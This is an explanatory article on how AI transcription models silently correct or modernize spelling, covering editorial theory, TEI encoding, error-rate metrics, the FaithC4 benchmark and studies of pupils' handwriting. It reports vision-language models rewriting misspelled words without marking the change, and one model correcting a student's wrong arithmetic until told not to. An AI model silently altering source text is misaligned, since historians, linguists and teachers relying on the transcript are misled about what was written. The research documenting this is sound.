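# Silent spelling correction and normalization by AI transcription models

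## What counts as a faithful transcription

AI models that transcribe documents often change the spelling without being asked to and without indicating the change. They correct misspellings in letters, modernize seventeenth-century spellings, and may replace dialect words or shortened words with full standard forms. A *silent correction* is any change to the source's wording or spelling that the transcription neither marks nor declares. Silent corrections cause trouble for anyone who needs to know what a writer put on paper as well as what the writer meant, especially historians and linguists.

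Whether a change counts as an error depends on what the transcription was supposed to keep. Scholarly editors debated what to keep for decades before this software existed, and most of their terms apply to AI transcription unchanged.

In a comic sonnet at the front of *Don Quixote*, another horse asks the hero's horse, Rocinante, why he is so thin. Rocinante answers that he works and never eats. Asked about his barley and straw, he says his master doesn't leave him a single mouthful. *Two Spelling Normalization Approaches Based on Large Language Models* (Domingo and Casacuberta, 2025) prints this exchange in old and modern spelling. The table gives the last two lines of the exchange, with a few words left out. The middle row is what an editor would get by regularizing *u* and *v* and changing nothing else.

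| Transcription | Text | Changes of spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic | ¿qué es de la ceuada […]? No me dexa mi amo ni vn bocado. | None |
| Lightly normalized | ¿qué es de la cevada […]? No me dexa mi amo ni un bocado. | *u* becomes *v* in *cevada*; *v* becomes *u* in *un* |
| Fully modernized | ¿qué es de la cebada […]? No me deja mi amo ni un bocado. | The same two letters regularized, and *v* becomes *b* in *cebada*; *x* becomes *j* in *deja* |

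A *diplomatic transcription* keeps the source's spelling, errors, abbreviations, capitals and punctuation as written. A *normalized transcription* brings the spelling or other features to a stated standard, usually the modern one. None of the three old spellings in the top row is a mistake. Printers of the time treated *u* and *v* as two shapes of one letter, and *x* spelled a sound that Spanish now writes with *j*. Replacing a form that was valid in its period is *modernization*. If the printer had set *bocdao* for *bocado*, fixing it would be a correction, which needs a different justification. The top row isn't strictly diplomatic either, because the opening question mark was introduced after the novel was published and an editor must have added it.

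### Words and their surface

In his 1950 essay "The Rationale of Copy-Text", the English bibliographer W. W. Greg drew the basic distinction between a text's *substantives*, the readings that affect the author's meaning, and its *accidentals*, such as spelling, punctuation and word division, which mainly affect its presentation. All three rows of the table have the same substantives.

Greg meant the distinction for editors of works that survive in several early printings. He advised them to base the new text on one printing, follow it for the accidentals, and judge each variant in the wording on its own merits. The two need separate treatment because copying affects them differently. The 1596 printing of Spenser's *Faerie Queene* introduced over 7,000 changes of spelling, nearly 800 of punctuation and over 500 of substance, according to *The Texts of Edmund Spenser's The Faerie Queene*. The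 poem's present editors attribute only about 150 of the substantive changes to Spenser. Calling spelling "accidental" did not mean that editors could disregard it. Spelling is the first part of a text to be lost in copying, so an editor who cares about it needs an early witness.

Manuscript editors distinguish more than two kinds of transcription. Driscoll's 2006 chapter on electronic editing, *Levels of transcription*, describes a range. At one end is the strictly diplomatic transcription, which keeps every feature that print can reasonably reproduce, including spelling, punctuation, capitals, word division, variant letter shapes and line breaks. It leaves abbreviations unexpanded, and in the strictest cases it also keeps the scribe's slips of the pen. At the other end are texts that keep only the words, and Driscoll wonders whether some of these are transcriptions at all. Menota's *Levels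 of text representation*, a handbook chapter for editors of medieval Nordic manuscripts, acknowledges that some scholars would call a normalized rendering an edition instead. It still uses "transcription" for all its levels, on the grounds that every level involves interpretation.

Texts between the extremes have labels such as "semi-diplomatic", but Driscoll finds a list of features more useful than the labels. Editorial traditions mix these features freely. An editor may keep all the original punctuation but add quotation marks around speech, or keep the original capitals but also capitalize every proper name. Many otherwise diplomatic editions expand unambiguous abbreviations without marking the supplied letters. "Diplomatic" therefore covers several decisions, and two texts with that label can treat the same abbreviation differently.

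### The quarrel over silent alteration

Driscoll does not say which level an editor should choose, but the American bibliographer G. Thomas Tanselle thought an editor should reproduce as many of the document's characteristics as print allows. Pierazzo's *A Rationale of Digital Documentary Editions* (2011) gives his list of these characteristics, which includes punctuation, spelling, letter shape, and the author's own errors and deleted words. In "The Editing of Historical Documents" (1978), which the Association for Documentary Editing's *ADE Newsletter* (1979) called provocative, Tanselle criticized historians for tidying the texts of letters and papers without showing where they had done so.

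A reader who disagrees with an editor's spelling change can undo it only if the change is marked, because otherwise nothing on the printed page distinguishes the editor's spelling from the writer's.

Some historians took the criticism of their editions badly. In *Reflections of an Unrepentant Editor*, Reingold (1983) defended Julian Boyd, the editor of Thomas Jefferson's papers, against what he saw as a fashion for deriding him. He predicted that people would read Boyd's volumes for knowledge and pleasure long after everyone in the dispute was dead. He may well be right, but an edition that people read for knowledge and pleasure can still mislead the rare reader who wants to study how the writer punctuated.

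Tanselle later hardened his position. In 1999 he and David Vander Meulen argued that transcription is incompatible with a conscious programme of alteration. Claus Huitfeldt and C. M. Sperberg-McQueen, two theorists of text encoding, answered in 2008 that transcription largely consists in "a systematic program of selective alteration", together with selective preservation. Pierazzo recounts the exchange and sides with Huitfeldt and Sperberg-McQueen. She argues that one could record endless facts about a handwritten page, down to the width of the gap between two letters, and that a transcription containing all of them would be as unmanageable as the page itself. Every transcriber therefore selects, and selecting is interpreting. Two scholars who follow the same rules will most likely still produce different transcriptions.

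This seems right as an account of transcription in general, but it settles less about spelling than it appears to. Huitfeldt has observed that competent readers agree on the vast majority of such decisions. Whether the printer set *dexa* or *deja* is about as close to plain fact as textual scholarship comes. An editor who prints *deja* has read a clear *x* and changed it to a *j*. Vander Meulen and Tanselle allowed for judgment about badly formed letters but objected to changing letters that anyone can read. Pierazzo thinks these two statements contradict each other, but they concern different acts. Driscoll, who is no purist about levels, also insists on keeping them apart. He knows of no more fundamental distinction in the field than the one between what is physically present in the source and what is not.

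Pierazzo's practical proposal is sound whether or not one accepts the theory. She lists the features a page can have (letter shapes, spelling, capitals and punctuation, abbreviations, revisions, layout and several more) and asks the editor to decide on each by considering five things: the purpose of the edition, the needs of its readers, the nature of the document, what the publishing technology can display, and cost. Her example is the digital edition of Jane Austen's fiction manuscripts. The editors wanted to document Austen's linguistic and spelling habits, so they kept *freind* for *friend*, distinguished long *s* from round *s*, and recorded dashes in three lengths. They did not record the exact position of every word inserted between the lines, because that would have taken an enormous amount of time and revealed little about how she worked, and readers had the photographs beside the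 text.

### Reasons to normalize, and the duty to say so

Nobody in this literature thinks that all readers need long *s*. Driscoll admits that strict diplomatic texts are often nearly unreadable to people without training in old scripts. Beecher argues in *Essence, Ethos and Early English texts* that the format of an Elizabethan book was neutral for its first readers but is antiquarian and distancing for modern ones. On that view, old spelling adds something the first audience never experienced, and a modernized text may come closer to the original effect. He also asks how much of the intended message is lost in modernization.

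Old spellings also make a transcription harder to search. Domingo and Casacuberta cite the *Linguistic Atlas of Late Medieval English*, which documents 45 forms of *it*, 64 of *she* and over 500 of *through*. A researcher who searches a diplomatic corpus for "through" will miss nearly all of that word's forms. Language-analysis software also works less well on old spellings, since developers mostly train it on modern text. Even printed texts can differ considerably from their modernized versions. Domingo and Casacuberta found a character-level difference of 7.9% for *Don Quixote* and 21.7% for a collection of eighteenth-century Slovene texts, whose authors used a different alphabet.

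Normalizing can also damage a substantive, even when the system is aimed at accidentals. One line in their test material, from Cervantes's plays, contains the command *Salid fuera* ("come out"). All four of their systems handled the old spellings elsewhere in the line, but they also altered *Salid*, which needed no change. Three of them turned it into *Salí*, which made the order a statement in the past tense. The systems were built for normalization, and two were small language models of an older generation (mT5 and mBART). This one example is little evidence of how often such errors happen.

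Normalization is a respectable choice, then, on condition that the editor declares it. Sperberg-McQueen, Huitfeldt and Marcoux (2026), in *Transcriptional implicature*, explain why so much hangs on the declaration. They start from the philosopher H. P. Grice, who analysed what speakers in a conversation can leave unsaid because everyone assumes it. Readers of transcripts make assumptions of the same kind. By default they take it that:

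- nothing in the source is missing from the transcript (*completeness*);
- nothing in the transcript comes from anywhere but the source (*purity*);
- each letter, word and sentence is of the same type as the one it copies (*type identity*).

Two further conditions ensure that the parts of the two texts correspond one to one. Each assumption holds unless the editor chooses otherwise or the custom of the field differs. A transcriber who normalizes spelling breaks the correspondence between letters but can preserve the correspondence between words. For example, *dexa* and *deja* are spelled differently but are the same word.

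The editors of William Penn's papers aimed at "a completely faithful transcript of each original text, including blemishes and errors". They kept misspellings and slips of the pen, and said so in their statement of method. Sperberg-McQueen and his co-authors, who discuss the edition as one of their cases, infer from this explicit statement that historical editors did not take the practice for granted. The Penn editors also admit that in seventeenth-century handwriting it is often a matter of judgment whether a *c* or an *s* is a capital, and that their readings are not definitive. Normalized texts require more explanation. *Transkription*, part of a Zurich handbook on digital editing, requires editors who produce a reading version to document in detail what they mean by "incorrect" and "outdated".

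Editors say they changed something "silently" when they announce the change in the preface but don't mark each instance in the text. Readers can allow for changes they have been told about. Silent correction by a model is worse because there is no preface, and often no policy that a preface could describe. An editor who modernizes *dexa* does it every time, whereas *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues, 2026) reports selective regularization by a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that the researchers had trained further on eighteenth-century print. When a model changes only some old forms, readers see the ones that remain and are reassured that the rest of the transcription is faithful.

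### How editors mark what they change

The most familiar mark is *[sic]*, Latin for "thus", which an editor places after an uncorrected error to show that it appears in the source. It works poorly for a text with an odd spelling in every line. Penn's editors evidently thought so, since they left it out entirely and explained obscure misspellings in footnotes. Among other print devices, Driscoll mentions angle brackets around letters that the scribe accidentally omitted, an asterisk on a corrected word with the original form in a note, and italics or brackets for letters that expand an abbreviation.

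Digital editors have a better option, since one file can hold both the original and the altered form. Most scholarly projects follow the guidelines of the Text Encoding Initiative (TEI), which define a shared set of tags for describing texts. The relevant tags come in pairs: *sic* holds an apparent error and *corr* its correction; *orig* holds an old or non-standard spelling and *reg* the regularized one; *abbr* holds an abbreviation and *expan* its expansion. In the current guidelines, a *choice* element wraps the two tags in a pair to mark them as alternatives for the same spot in the text.

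The encoding of *dexa* uses a *choice* element that contains an *orig* element with the original spelling, *dexa*, followed by a *reg* element with the modern spelling, *deja*. A program can display only the text in *orig* to produce the diplomatic line, or only the text in *reg* to produce the modern line.

To use the pairs, an editor must also decide whether an unusual form such as Austen's *freind* is a mistake, which goes in *sic*, or the writer's own spelling, which goes in *orig*. Pierazzo refers to Austen's "favoured spellings", which suggests *orig*. Driscoll discusses a different problem with abbreviations. In the Latin *fratrū*, the stroke over the *u* stands for one specific letter, *m*, so an editor can mark just that letter as supplied. But inserting the missing letters around the two capitals in *MS.* would produce "ManuScript", so the editor has to expand the whole word as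 a unit.

This takes more work, because in a text with highly irregular spelling the encoder would have to tag every word. Driscoll suggests leaving that to a later stage and automating part of it. The benefit is that the same transcription can serve both scholars and general readers. Visitors to the Austen edition can switch abbreviations, line breaks, deletions and additions on and off to move between a diplomatic view and a reading view. People now try to get the same arrangement from models.

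### What a spelling is evidence of

Spelling can date a text. Peter the Great's reforms removed a number of old Slavonic letters from Russian printing, and the reform of 1918 removed several more, so the letters on a Russian page show roughly when it was printed. Levchenko (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR*, points out that even the Russian National Corpus often presents eighteenth-century texts in post-1918 spelling, which erases that information. A transcriber can also make a text look older than it is by inserting letters that had already been dropped when it was printed.

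Spelling can also show where a text was written. Medieval scribes in different regions favoured different forms of *through*, and the atlas that lists the 500 forms uses them to study dialects. Replacing them all with a single spelling would make a corpus easier to search but would remove this evidence of dialect.

Spelling is much of the surviving evidence of how people spoke before sound recording. Writers without a fixed standard tended to spell what they heard, and even letter shapes may indicate pronunciation. In Driscoll's example, Old Norse scribes frequently used a small capital for a double consonant. Printing it as an ordinary capital gives a false picture of capitalization, but Driscoll thinks printing two lowercase letters arguably normalizes too much.

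A child's or a soldier's misspellings also show what that person had learned and what rules they used to guess the rest. A settled habit like *freind* can help identify who wrote out or composed a page, if someone has recorded the habit elsewhere. The Austen editors kept her dashes, word breaks and spellings to measure how consistent she was across manuscripts and periods of her life. Correcting a single word would not ruin such a measurement, but a transcriber who corrected most of the misspellings would make the writer seem unusually regular, and nothing in the transcription would suggest otherwise.

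### People do it too

Human copyists also alter spelling, so their work is not a neutral baseline. Medieval scribes commonly turned a text into their own dialect as they copied it, and the people who made the 7,000 spelling changes in the 1596 *Faerie Queene* had the earlier printing to work from. Modern scholars do this to a lesser degree. Sperberg-McQueen and colleagues note that when a manuscript is worn or the handwriting is difficult, transcribers tend to read words as correctly spelled and sentences as grammatical unless there is evidence to the contrary. They connect this with the philosophical principle of charity. Transcribers may be unaware that they have made a choice, because the charitable reading is simply what they see.

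It is harder to say how often people correct without noticing. Sperberg-McQueen and colleagues describe the tendency but do not count how often it occurs, and the printers of 1596 may have altered Spenser's spelling deliberately to suit the habits of their shop. This evidence does not justify concluding that a careful human transcriber and a model go wrong at similar rates. Still, human readers are charitable mainly where the page is doubtful, so the comparison raises the question of whether a model also changes letters that are perfectly clear.

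### From image to text

*Traditional OCR* (optical character recognition) systems, such as Tesseract and docTR, first find the regions of the page that contain text, then cut each region into lines. A recognizer takes the image of one line and outputs the characters that best match the shapes in it. Some systems also use a word list or simple statistics about which letters follow which, but they rely little on a model of language. Their errors tend to be confusions between similar shapes, such as *rn* for *m* or *f* for the long *s*.

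A *vision-language model* (VLM) gets to text by another route. Its developers join an image encoder to a large language model, that is, a model trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. The encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The language model receives those numbers together with a written instruction, such as a request to transcribe the page, and generates the answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. In symbols, if the output consists of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the model assigns it the probability

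P(*y* | image, instruction) = P(*y*₁ | image, instruction) × P(*y*₂ | *y*₁, image, instruction) × P(*y*₃ | *y*₁, *y*₂, image, instruction) × …

Every factor depends on the image and the words so far. The model's *language prior* is the probability it would assign to a text without the image. The prior helps a great deal on a smudged page. But if modern Spanish dominated the training text, the prior favours *deja* over the older spelling *dexa* whether or not the page is smudged.

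The two families overlap. TrOCR, which Vesalainen and colleagues compared with Qwen, reads one line at a time like traditional OCR, but it too has a decoder that generates text step by step. Its developers trained it on pairs of line images and transcriptions, penalizing each departure from the correct characters. Qwen's developers trained it on a broad mixture of images, text and instructions, from which it also learned to transcribe. *OCR-specialized VLMs* have the architecture of a VLM but are trained mainly on documents.

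VLMs can process a whole page at once, so a word at the top can influence how they read a word at the bottom. In a pipeline that feeds the recognizer one line at a time, that influence stops at the end of the line. This is one reason Vesalainen and colleagues gave both their models single lines.

### Reference transcriptions and error rates

To score a system, researchers compare its output with a *reference transcription*, a text that people have checked against the source. Levchenko's reference covers 1,029 pages from eighteenth-century Russian books. A TrOCR model produced a first draft, and one expert corrected all of it in two passes, keeping the period spelling, the hyphenation and the printers' errors. A second person checked a sample of 500 lines and agreed with 99.93% of the characters. Human-checked references are good, but they still have a small error rate.

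The standard measure is the *character error rate* (CER). A program finds the smallest number of single-character substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I) that would turn the output into the reference, and divides by the number of characters in the reference (N):

CER = (S + D + I) / N

The *word error rate* (WER) is the same calculation with words as the units. Suppose the reference is the diplomatic line *No me dexa mi amo ni vn bocado.* It has 8 words and 31 characters, counting spaces and the full stop. A model outputs the modern version, *No me deja mi amo ni un bocado.* It has substituted two characters, so the CER is 2/31, or 6.5%. Two of the eight words are wrong, so the WER is 25%.

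Domingo and Casacuberta define error rates slightly differently, dividing by the length of the system's output instead of the reference, which makes little difference unless the two lengths diverge. Because insertions count as errors, a rate can exceed 100%. Tesseract had a CER of 21.55% and a WER of 126.10% on a sample of 100 of Levchenko's pages. The method of averaging across lines also matters, because one wrong character gives a CER of 50% in a two-digit page number but 2% in a line of fifty characters. Vesalainen and colleagues therefore weight lines by length.

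Researchers also normalize text before they count errors. That study preserved long *s*, ligatures, capitals and every old spelling, but collapsed repeated spaces and turned all kinds of dash into a plain hyphen in both the reference and the output. It disclosed these changes, as a good editor would. The same treatment would have erased the differences between the three lengths of dash in Austen's manuscripts before any errors were counted.

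Neither rate distinguishes one kind of error from another. A system that misread *amo* as *arno* would also need two edits and get the same 6.5% CER as the model that modernized two words, so a low CER can hide normalization. Both rates also depend on the spelling of the reference. If the reference is a modern-spelling edition of *Don Quixote*, the output with *deja* and *un* has no errors, and the system that copied the page exactly gets the 6.5% CER.

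## How often models correct misspelled words

Error rates count both misreadings and corrections, so counting corrections separately requires knowing what is on the page and which standard word a model would expect there. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues at Amazon (2026) knew both because they introduced the misspellings themselves. They altered some of the words in text from C4, a large collection of web text, turned the result into page images and ran 15 systems on them. They call the benchmark FaithC4.

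### How FaithC4 works

The benchmark has 1,455 single-page documents, of which 500 are in English, 500 in Chinese and 455 in Korean. Each document exists in a clean version and in altered versions of up to three kinds:

- Scrambling shuffles the letters inside a word and normally leaves the first and last in place, so that *standard* becomes *sdanartd*.
- Random substitution replaces every letter with another from the same script, which turns *standard* into something like *xkpmewqi*.
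- Look-alike substitution swaps letters for similar shapes, such as *e* for *a* or *rn* for *m*.

Lee and colleagues altered only words of four or more letters, and altered enough of them that each kind of alteration changed about 5% of the characters on a page. An average English page had 599 words, of which they altered 25 to 46. Chinese has no spaces between words, so on Chinese pages they altered runs of four characters and left out scrambling. They set all the text in clean 9-point type.

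The general-purpose VLMs all received the same prompt: "Extract all text from this document image. Output document text only." The prompt doesn't mention errors, so how each model handled them was its default behaviour. The OCR-specialized VLMs ran with the prompts or settings their developers recommend.

Scrambling can turn the word *problem* into *prbolem*. The text is altered before it is made into an image, so *prbolem* becomes the correct answer. A system that outputs *problem* instead has made one substitution in about 599 words, which adds 0.17 percentage points to the page's WER. At the character level, the same correction counts as two edits out of roughly 3,500 characters, or less than 0.06 points. Lee and colleagues calculate the rise they report by subtracting the system's WER on the clean pages from its WER on the altered ones.

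They also sorted the errors on altered words in scrambled English pages into four classes. An output is *rewritten* if it matches the original word (*problem*). It is *close* if it is within two edits of the altered form (*prbolern*), and *moderate* if it is more than two edits away but shares at least half the characters. Any other error is *wrong*.

### Results by type of system

The table gives the results for scrambled English pages. The last column is the product of the two columns before it.

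| System | Type | Rise in WER (points) | Altered words with an error | Rewrites as a share of those errors | Rewrites as a share of altered words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| docTR | Traditional OCR | 0.12 | 0.80% | 0% | 0% |
| Tesseract | Traditional OCR | 0.17 | 0.69% | 0% | 0% |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | OCR-specialized VLM | 0.61 | 1.15% | 16.16% | 0.2% |
| LightOnOCR-2-1B | OCR-specialized VLM | 1.40 | 1.96% | 53.69% | 1.1% |
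| DeepSeek-OCR-2 | OCR-specialized VLM | 2.47 | 5.95% | 13.52% | 0.8% |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | OCR-specialized VLM | 3.19 | 4.03% | 7.87% | 0.3% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | OCR-specialized VLM | 3.42 | 4.81% | 58.63% | 2.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | General-purpose VLM | 0.13 | 0.60% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | General-purpose VLM | 0.97 | 3.49% | 1.65% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | General-purpose VLM | 1.94 | 3.37% | 23.99% | 0.8% |
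| Qwen3.5-4B | General-purpose VLM | 2.29 | 3.00% | 27.35% | 0.8% |
| Gemma4-E4B | General-purpose VLM | 2.44 | 3.92% | 30.25% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | General-purpose VLM | 3.31 | 3.95% | 31.33% | 1.2% |
| Gemma4-E2B | General-purpose VLM | 3.44 | 5.54% | 35.45% | 2.0% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | General-purpose VLM | 6.90 | 10.40% | 46.37% | 4.8% |

Across all three kinds of alteration, the WER of the traditional OCR systems rose by at most 0.72 points in English. The increase was 0.1 to 3.4 points for the OCR-specialized VLMs and similar for most general-purpose VLMs, but it reached 6.9 points for InternVL3.5-4B. The WER of Gemini-3-Flash, also a general-purpose VLM, rose by at most 0.23 points, about the same as traditional OCR.

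Lee and colleagues conclude that the damage increases with the strength of the language prior, which is weakest in traditional OCR and strongest in general-purpose VLMs. The category averages fit this explanation better than the results for individual systems do. MinerU2.5-Pro is a VLM but was nearly as steady as Tesseract, a traditional OCR system. olmOCR and LightOnOCR, the two systems with the largest share of rewrites among their errors, are both specialized for OCR. Someone choosing software for an archive would therefore learn more from a particular model's results than from its category.

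A model's accuracy on clean pages is a poor predictor of how it handles misspellings. LightOnOCR had the lowest word error rate on clean English pages, 0.14%, but more than half of its errors on scrambled words were rewrites. Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.5-4B both got 0.35% of words wrong on clean pages but behaved quite differently on pages with misspellings.

The table gives some reason to expect newer models to do better. It includes two generations each of Gemini Flash and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and in both families the newer model had the smaller rise in English.

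### What share of misspellings the models corrected

olmOCR's figure of 58.63% is easy to misread. The paper's text describes such figures as shares of the altered words, saying for example that Qwen3.5-4B "rewrites 27.4% of perturbed words". It also mentions a maximum of 65%, higher than any figure in its table.

The percentages in the four classes must be shares of each system's errors, not of all altered words. They add up to 100% for every system, and there is no class for words transcribed correctly. Tesseract has 77.30% in the close class and the rest in moderate and wrong. If these were shares of all altered words, Tesseract would have misread every one, but another table in the same paper reports errors on 0.69% of them.

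olmOCR made errors on 4.81% of the scrambled words, and 58.63% of those errors restored the original word. Multiplying the two gives about 2.8% of scrambled words. By the same calculation InternVL3.5-4B comes out highest, at 4.8%, and most of the other VLMs are between 0.2% and 2%. A separate experiment in the paper points to the same order of magnitude: when Lee and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read a single highlighted word, it restored 4.9% of the scrambled ones.

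In this test, these models copied most scrambled words as written, contrary to the popular belief that VLMs fix every typo. Even so, a correction rate of 2.8% would produce about 280 silent corrections in a collection with 10,000 misspellings.

### Errors in the words nobody altered

Altering a few words also made the systems worse at transcribing the rest of the page. Qwen3-VL-4B got 0.40% of words wrong on clean English pages and 2.93% of the *unaltered* words wrong on scrambled pages. This 7.3-fold increase is the largest the paper reports for a general-purpose VLM. Its figures for olmOCR imply a larger increase, from 0.42% to 3.76%, or about ninefold. Gemini-3-Flash's error rate on scrambled pages was 1.2 times its clean rate, and the two traditional systems' error rates never exceeded 2.7 times their clean rates under any alteration.

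Errors on unaltered words account for most of the rise in WER. About 7.3% of the words on a scrambled English page are altered. olmOCR got 4.81% of these wrong, or 0.35% of all the words on the page. Its errors on unaltered words add another 3.5%. Rewrites make up only about 0.2 points of olmOCR's 3.42-point rise and roughly 0.35 points of InternVL3.5-4B's 6.9-point rise. The rise in WER therefore measures how much misspellings disrupt a system overall, not how often it silently corrects them.

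Lee and colleagues classified only the errors on altered words, so it is less clear what the errors on unaltered words were. They suspect a common cause for both, because Qwen3.5-4B rewrites often and its errors are widely spread, while neither is true of Gemini-3-Flash. LightOnOCR fits this explanation less well, because rewrites made up a far larger share of its errors than of Qwen3.5-4B's, yet its errors were less widely spread. An editor who proofreads only the odd-looking words will miss most of the errors.

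### Chinese and Korean

Lee and colleagues say that the order of the three types of system holds in all three languages. It is hard to see in Chinese, where, of two general-purpose models, Qwen3-VL-4B had no rise in CER and Gemma4-E2B had a rise of up to 8.63 points. Gemma4-E2B also failed outright on many Chinese pages, mostly by repeating itself, and the researchers had to exclude those pages from its score.

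In Korean, random substitution hurt Tesseract more than any other system, raising its WER by 3.59 points. Tesseract already got 40.10% wrong on clean Korean pages, so its steadiness in English doesn't make it a good choice for Korean. Gemini-3-Flash also did worse in Korean than in English, with WER rising by 1.3 to 2.1 points. Misspellings therefore affect transcription in Korean as well as English, but systems have to be ranked separately for each language.

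### How far the results carry

The right answer in FaithC4 is always known and legible, but its misspellings aren't ones that people make. A pupil who doesn't know how to spell a word usually writes something that sounds like it, and seldom shuffles its middle letters as FaithC4 does. A model could well correct such a spelling more often than a scrambled one, since Lee and colleagues found, by inspecting one model's internal values, that the model rewrote words mainly when the altered form had barely changed those values. FaithC4 can't test this possibility.

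Scrambled letters give clearer evidence of correction than look-alike substitutions. A system that reads *m* where the page has *rn* in 9-point type may have just misread the shapes, but nothing about the shape of *prbolem* suggests *problem* to a reader who doesn't know the word.

The pages were also free of stains, blur and handwriting, which leave more room for guessing. Most of the models were small. The open general-purpose models had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the commercial ones were the light versions, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini Flash. A side test with larger Qwen models gave no evidence that size alone removes the problem, but no company's largest model was tested.

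Lee and colleagues made one check on real documents. They asked systems to find Amazon product codes, such as *B0CNSR37BD*, in 150 product-compliance files. In one setup, a VLM read the page images directly. In the other, an OCR system transcribed the page and a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picked the codes out of the text. The median F1, a score that combines how many codes a system found with how many of its answers were right, was 68.6% for the direct setup and 93.5% for the two-step one. The systems most affected by random substitution in FaithC4 also tended to do worse here. But a product code has no standard spelling for a model to restore, and the two-step systems used a stronger model to find the codes. The check supports the claim that VLMs have trouble with unpredictable strings, but it provides little evidence about misspelled words.

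### What a teacher needs to see

Schools often transcribe pupils' work to see the misspellings, which show a teacher what a pupil has yet to learn. Software that gives feedback on the spelling of handwritten work can find only the errors that the transcription preserves.

The problem is older than VLMs. *Recognizing Learner Handwriting Retaining Orthographic Errors for Enabling Fine-Grained Error Feedback* (Gold, Laarmann-Quante and Zesch, 2023) illustrates it with a handwritten *dounut*. A recognizer that uses only letter shapes may output *clounut*, because the *d* looks a bit like *cl*, and the pupil gets blamed for an error they didn't make. A recognizer biased toward known words outputs *donut*, which hides the real error. A human reader uses the word to work out that the first letter is a *d*, and still notices the extra *u*.

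Gold and colleagues worked with FD-LEX, a collection of about 5,600 scanned pages by some 940 German pupils in the fifth and ninth grades. The pupils had written freely about a picture or a short story, so the errors are their own. The original transcribers had other research in mind and normalized the spelling. Gold and colleagues transcribed 1,350 pages again and kept every misspelling. Two annotators both worked on about 90 of these pages, and their character-level agreement was 0.98. Comparing the new transcriptions with the old ones, the researchers found fewer errors in the ninth grade than in the fifth, and fewer at academic-track schools than at comprehensives. They could not have measured either difference from the normalized transcriptions alone.

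They then trained a small neural recognizer on the new transcriptions and tried it with different word lists, which restrict the output to the words they contain. Without a list, the recognizer had a WER of 34.7% on the test pages. With a list of about 45,000 word forms from children's books, the WER fell to 29.6%. But the list contained only correct spellings, so the recognizer could no longer output *komen* for *kommen* ("to come"), however clearly a pupil had written it. This may be why the CER rose slightly, from 10.7% to 11.3%.

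To let the recognizer output misspellings, Gold and colleagues generated errors that German spelling rules make likely, such as *komen* for *kommen* ("come") or *Walt* for *Wald* ("forest"), with up to two errors per word. This expanded the children's-book list to 14 million entries, which gave the recognizer so many wrong forms to choose from that the WER rose slightly, to 30.1%, although the CER fell to 10.0%. Adding vocabulary from the pupils' own topics, also with generated misspellings, gave the best result, a WER of 25.9% and a CER of 9.0%. About one word in four was still wrong, and because the scores cover all words, they don't show how many misspellings each version kept.

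OCR can also introduce spelling errors that the writer didn't make, so removing the language prior does not solve the problem by itself. *Automatic Essay Scoring and Feedback Generation in Basque Language Learning* (2025) reports that models sometimes presented OCR mistakes as examples of learners' errors, although the digitized essays had a CER of only 3.01%. In *Show, don't tell*, Yasin and Zesch (2026) tested four OCR tools, none of them a VLM, as a basis for marking errors on handwritten pages, and judged all four inadequate for classrooms. The best, Google's cloud service, had a CER of 3% on one collection of English handwriting and 8% on another.

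### VLMs on learners' essays

*Evaluation of Optical Character Recognition Accuracy of Claude Opus 4* (Yeşilyurt, 2025), from a Turkish university, is the most relevant test of a current kind of model. Yeşilyurt photographed 30 English essays that intermediate students had handwritten in class, and told Claude Opus 4, a general-purpose model from 2025, to transcribe them without correcting anything. On average, the model got 98.51% of characters and 96.48% of words right. Word accuracy in single essays ranged from 88.48% to 100%.

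The results are good, but they don't show how often the model corrected misspellings. Yeşilyurt sorted the errors into six types, of which substitution was the most common, with 89 cases. None of the types is for corrected misspellings, so changing *becuase* to *because* would probably count as a substitution, as would a misreading such as *flow* for *flaw*. The reference transcriptions may also contain corrections. Each student typed up their own essay and tried to keep its peculiarities, but it is hard to preserve a mistake without knowing it is one. If a student accidentally typed the correct spelling, the scoring would treat the model's correction as accurate and a faithful copy as an error.

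Yeşilyurt proposes that teachers need only spot-check transcriptions with word accuracy above 95%, because those essays kept more of their sentences intact. That threshold may be reasonable for judging an argument, but it isn't for judging spelling. If a student misspells one word in twenty, a model could correct every misspelling and still reach 95%.

Other reports describe VLMs improving students' work but don't say how often it happens. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini corrected a student who had written 3 + 2 = 6, until the researchers told it not to. This was an arithmetic error rather than a misspelling, but correcting either one hides a mistake from the grader. No More Marking, an assessment provider, uses AI to compare pupils' writing in pairs. Its help page *AI handwriting transcriptions* (February 2026) warns that transcription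 can turn very young children's scribbles into complex sentences, so a script that no teacher can read may win its comparisons. The company has little reason to exaggerate a fault in its own product. It tells schools to look at the original scripts, check the transcriptions and investigate surprising results.

Models' corrections may also be inconsistent or wrong. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) reports that VLMs fixed some misspellings in a Uruguayan archive and left others. In *Vision Language Models Are Not (Yet) Spelling Correctors*, Liang and Zhang (2025) asked models to correct real Chinese and English spelling errors in photographs. Models of that generation, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, did much worse than people. A model can therefore be unreliable at correcting spelling on request and still correct some misspellings without being asked.

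How much silent correction matters in a school depends on what the transcription is for. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) describes an automated scoring system built on a language model, which the researchers tested by adding artificial misspellings to students' answers. The average scores hardly changed until about 30% of the characters were wrong. The researchers intended this, so that students wouldn't have to worry about spelling during the test. A transcription that corrected every misspelling would make almost no difference to the marks from such a system, but it would remove the errors that a spelling diagnosis needs.

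No one seems to have directly counted how many misspellings a current VLM removes when it transcribes pupils' handwriting. Researchers could do this with the pages that Gold and colleagues transcribed. Each page has both the pupil's spelling and the normalized one, so they could check which of the two a model's output matches.

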